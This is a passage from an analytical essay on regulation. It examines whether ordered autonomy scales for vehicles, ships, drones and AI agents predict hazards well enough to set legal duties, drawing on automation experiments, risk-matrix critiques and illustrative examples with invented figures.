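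Examples outside these rules are also evidence against a general link between automation and danger. Shneiderman rates airbags high on automation and low on human control, because they must deploy before anyone could approve it. He rates land mines low on both automation and human control.

A regulator may also place a system at the wrong level. Pittman points out that a system in use may behave with more or less autonomy than its designers specified. A rule could then impose duties on the wrong systems, even if higher levels were always more dangerous.

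### What happens when automation fails

Defenders of ordered scales can cite experiments on how people work with machines. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

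Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems using the four stages of a task that Sheridan helped to define, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A system counted as more automated if it did more at a given stage or also covered later stages. This is a partial order, so it can't rank two systems when one automates an early stage heavily and the other automates a later stage lightly. They acknowledged this, and none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the pairs that cause the most trouble for regulators.

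They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how closely each result followed the ranking. A value of +1 means the result always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
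| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

This is the best evidence that the order predicts something. It is fairly strong for performance while the automation works and weaker for the other outcomes. Awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The workload result was borderline. Most participants were students, and the method recorded whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was.

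The effect was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that also helps them choose what to do. The average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but it comes from at most four experiments, because at least two of the six didn't measure this.

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it doesn't settle whether more automation is more dangerous, because the two halves of the effect pull in opposite directions. Suppose mistakes cost $2 per task with light automation and $1 with heavy automation while everything works. When the automation fails, they cost $10 and $40. (These figures are invented.) If it fails in a fraction *f* of tasks, the two designs cost the same when

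2(1 − *f*) + 10*f* = 1(1 − *f*) + 40*f*

which gives *f* = 1/31. Heavy automation is cheaper if it fails less often than once in 31 tasks, and light automation is cheaper if it fails more often. A regulator would need the failure rate as well as the level.

A hazard can also disappear near the top of a scale. Slow takeovers are a danger at SAE's Level 3 but not at Level 4, where nobody has to take over, so a duty to train people for takeovers shouldn't simply increase with the level.

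### Tests in nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that findings from simple laboratory tasks apply to professionals doing complicated work. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas under the lumberjack effect it should fall. Neither workload nor performance when something failed changed in the expected way.

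Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested how crews cope when automation fails, because a valve in the plant failed while the computer support kept working. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. The eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

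Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). But the objection about the valve is serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns what people do after they lose the support they rely on. The experiment is better evidence that automation can help a crew handle plant faults. That is still useful to a regulator, who has to consider both equipment faults and software failures.

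The 2020 result wasn't the only one of its kind. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed several older simulator studies:

- In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.
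- In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped with failures. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost touch with the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
- In a 1998 study, three experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this from records of what the automatic devices and the operators did.

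The 1998 study is the most relevant to ordered scales. Jamieson and Skraaning counted how often the automatic devices acted, added up how long they ran, and tried subtracting the operators' manual work. None of these calculations matched the experts' classification, and the researchers could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by choosing among them. The flats compared earlier have the same problem, since a buyer can reverse their order by giving the garden more weight. Ranking is even harder in a control room because nobody has agreed on what to measure.

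In a separate exchange about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, a regulator can't learn what to expect in a power plant from more laboratory experiments.

Researchers have kept finding the effect in simpler settings. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. The software missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups.

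Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation in the simulation. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of these conflicts they resolved, but the less automated group raised more false alarms.

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and overestimated how ready they were to respond.

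Together, the experiments indicate that when two versions of a system automate the same task to different degrees, people probably recover more slowly from a failure of the more automated version. There is little evidence that this holds for expert crews running a whole plant. Slow recovery is also only one hazard, and a regulator usually has to deal with several.

### Two hazards on one ladder

An invented example shows how a second hazard can defeat a single ranking. It uses four kinds of ship, steered either by a person ashore or by software, with or without a crew. The figures are accidents per 10,000 voyages:

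| Ship | Accidents after losing the data link | Accidents from an inattentive crew |
|---|---|---|
| Steered from shore, crewed | 3 | 2 |
| Steered from shore, uncrewed | 12 | 0 |
| Steered by software, crewed | 1 | 8 |
| Steered by software, uncrewed | 2 | 0 |

From fewest link accidents to most, the ranking is the crewed software ship, the uncrewed software ship, the crewed shore-steered ship and the uncrewed shore-steered ship. In that order, accidents from inattention number 8, 0, 2 and 0, so they fall, rise and fall again. Because all four link figures are different, only this order and its reverse make link accidents move in one direction. No single ranking can therefore put both hazards in order, even if the regulator allows one duty to become lighter as the level rises.

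Now suppose that the regulator has two possible duties, a backup data link and regular checks that the crew is alert. A ship needs a duty if the hazard it addresses causes at least three accidents per 10,000 voyages. The regulator ranks the ships first by whether software steers and then by whether they are uncrewed, and imposes both duties on the top two levels:

| Level | Ship | What it needs | What the rule requires | Misplaced duties |
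|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered from shore, crewed | Backup link | Nothing | 1 missing |
| 2 | Steered from shore, uncrewed | Backup link | Nothing | 1 missing |
| 3 | Steered by software, crewed | Alertness checks | Both | 1 unnecessary |
| 4 | Steered by software, uncrewed | Nothing | Both | 2 unnecessary |

The rule makes eight decisions, one for each of two duties on each of four ships. Five are wrong, including one that requires alertness checks on a ship with no crew. Ranking the ships by crew first would swap levels 2 and 3, but five decisions would still be wrong. Two would omit a needed duty, and three would impose an unnecessary one.

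Much of the trouble comes from putting both duties in one tier. If the regulator kept the original ranking but required a backup link at levels 1 and 2 and alertness checks at levels 3 and 4, the only remaining mistake would be requiring alertness checks on the ship without a crew. So a regulator can get fairly good results from a poor ranking by choosing a separate cut-off for each duty. But the regulator then has to examine each hazard, which is the work the tiers were supposed to save.

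The figures were chosen to make an ordered scale perform badly. If link accidents and inattention rose together, the same rule could make no mistakes. The example shows only that the result depends on how the hazards are related, which a regulator can't tell from the levels.

### Ratings that do worse than guessing

A rating that combines how often a hazard happens with how much harm it does can also mislead. Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of frequency on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

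*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak counts as negligible, which makes its overall rating medium, while the larger leak gets a high rating. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, so the machine with the lower rating leaks more than five times as much fuel.

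Cox also found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Under some conditions, a matrix does worse than a coin toss. Suppose that probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is high on both gets a high rating, one that is high on either gets medium, and the rest get low. Suppose also that the more damaging hazards are rarer, so that the two numbers always add up to 0.75:

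| Hazard | Probability | Damage | Rating | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The hazard rated low is more than twice as large. If one number is above 0.5, the other must be below 0.25, so their product is less than 0.125. If neither is above 0.5, the product is at least 0.125. Every medium hazard is therefore smaller than every low one, and ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate, since it would get about half the comparisons right.

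Cox's basic proof of ranking errors assumes that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. His worse-than-random result holds only when the two are negatively correlated, meaning that severe events tend to be rarer. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepted that matrices "can indeed be very useful" when probability and impact rise together. However, he thought that negative correlation might be common in practice.

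The kind of correlation that spoils a risk matrix could also make an autonomy scale misleading. People may leave an AI agent alone mainly when little can go wrong, and some of the actions in Anthropic's sample fit that pattern. If all owners behaved this way, a regulator who inspected the most autonomous agents first would reach the most dangerous ones last, and would do better to pick agents at random. Other actions in the sample were high on both risk and autonomy, so nobody can yet say which pattern is more common.

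### One vehicle on nine scales

A regulator who borrows a cut-off from another field also faces the problem that the scales rate the same arrangement differently. One example is an empty vehicle that a remote driver steers the whole way, with no automation engaged. The vehicle is a car, a ship or a drone, depending on the scale. For the AI agent scales, the table treats the vehicle's software as the agent and the remote driver as its user.

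| Scale | Where the vehicle goes | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's levels for cars | Level 0 | Lowest of six |
| IMO's former degrees for ships | Degree Three | Third of four |
| Rødseth's automation degrees for ships | 0 or 1 | Lowest or second-lowest of five |
| Autonomous Control Levels for drones | 0 | Lowest of eleven |
| JARUS's automation levels for drones | 0 | Lowest of six |
| SORA's levels for drone flights | I to VI, depending on the flight | Any of six |
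| Feng and colleagues' levels for agents | 1 | Lowest of five |
| Safin and Balta's two scales for agents | Autonomy 1, reach 5 | Lowest on one, highest on the other |
| Fisher and colleagues' levels for any system | No autonomy | Lowest of seven |

Most of the scales put the vehicle at the bottom because they measure only what software does. Fisher and colleagues state that a fully remote-controlled robot isn't autonomous. IMO's list is the exception because it also covers who is aboard. Safin and Balta's reach scale gives the vehicle the top rating because a crash is hard to undo, whoever is steering.

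Suppose the regulators of ships, cars and drones each required a backup data link at the third level of their autonomy scale and above. The rule would cover a remotely steered ship but not a remotely steered car or a manually flown drone, although all three lose the person steering them if the link fails. Under SORA, a risk assessment method for drones, the requirements for the drone would depend on where it flew.

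Scales that agree about remote control can still differ in other ways. Fisher and colleagues adapted SAE's levels but added a "low" level for simple tasks that a machine does with nobody ready to take over. They placed this level below systems that assist an operator, so an unsupervised machine can rank below a supervised one.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Regulators have tried at least four alternatives to a single autonomy scale. The table applies each to the four invented ships, with the same two duties:

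| Remedy | Existing example | Mistakes out of eight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for each function or hazard | MASS Code | 0 | More to describe and inspect |
| Several factors combined into one level | SORA | 3, all unnecessary duties | Needs factors that someone can measure |
| A threshold for each type of risk | AI companies' frameworks | 0 | Someone has to estimate every risk |
| A yes-or-no test | UK Automated Vehicles Act | 5 | All the duties start or stop at one line |

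The regulator sets the combined level at the higher of a ship's two accident figures and imposes both duties if that level is at least three. The yes-or-no test is whether software steers the ship, which has the same form as the UK's test but is not the same test. Because the figures are invented, the counts show how each remedy can fail but not which is best.

*Duties for each function or hazard* suit systems whose dangers differ in kind. On the invented ships, a regulator could require a backup link wherever someone steers remotely, and alertness checks wherever a crew supervises software steering. In the Boeing 737 MAX, Shneiderman writes, an automatic control system relied on one sensor, the manual didn't describe the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. A single autonomy level for the whole aircraft could have missed this, since trained pilots were in the cockpit throughout.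 A rule requiring the maker to explain each automatic function and how to switch it off would have addressed the problem directly.

The cost is extra work for inspectors and, as with the MASS Code, less predictability for owners.

*Combining factors into a level* gives regulators the convenience of a single number. It works for drones because operators can look up or measure the factors. For an AI agent, reviewers would have to choose the scores, and bands of scores can produce the reversals that Cox described. The level also doesn't show which factor is high. For the invented ships, the regulator would have to impose three unnecessary duties to cover every duty that a ship needed.

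*A threshold for each type of risk* removes the need to compare unlike dangers. An AI company can restrict answers about pathogens without deciding whether pathogens are worse than cyberattacks. But setting thresholds requires a reliable estimate of each risk, while a duty for each function requires only a description of the design. A danger without a threshold may also get little attention. Companies that set their own thresholds can change the tests as their models approach those thresholds.

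A yes-or-no test is best for questions that need one answer, such as whether a person in the car can be prosecuted for how it drives. It is much worse for deciding how much protection a system needs, because a slight change to a product can add or remove every duty at once.

A regulator can also reduce the need for classification by imposing some duties on everyone. Shneiderman recommends logs that investigators can use after a failure, reports of near misses, and independent oversight by bodies such as insurers and certification organisations. Both remotely steered and driverless cars can keep logs, for example. But universal duties have to be cheap enough for the simplest products, so they can't replace stronger requirements for dangerous ones.

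### When one ordered scale is good enough

A single scale works well when it covers one function and each level adds to the one below. For example, adaptive cruise control, adaptive cruise control with lane-centring, and software that also watches the road form an order, and the experiments on recovery suggest that this order partly predicts how the person responds. Whole ships can rarely be ranked this way, because one may automate its navigation while another automates its engines.

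The duty also has to follow the scale's order. SAE's levels are a reasonable basis for telling drivers whether they must watch the road, since that is part of what the levels mean, but a poor one for cybersecurity requirements. A remotely driven Level 0 car may need better protection than a Level 3 car that can drive without a data link. A regulator can check for this problem by looking for a system just below the proposed cut-off that needs the duty more than one just above it. If several are easy to find, the duty should depend on something other than the level.

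A rough order can be enough when mistakes do little harm. If two neighbouring levels are the wrong way round, it matters little to a company describing its products in a brochure or a researcher choosing which agents to study first. It also matters little to a regulator who uses levels only to decide which designs to examine first, provided the regulator then examines each hazard and randomly checks some designs at the low levels.
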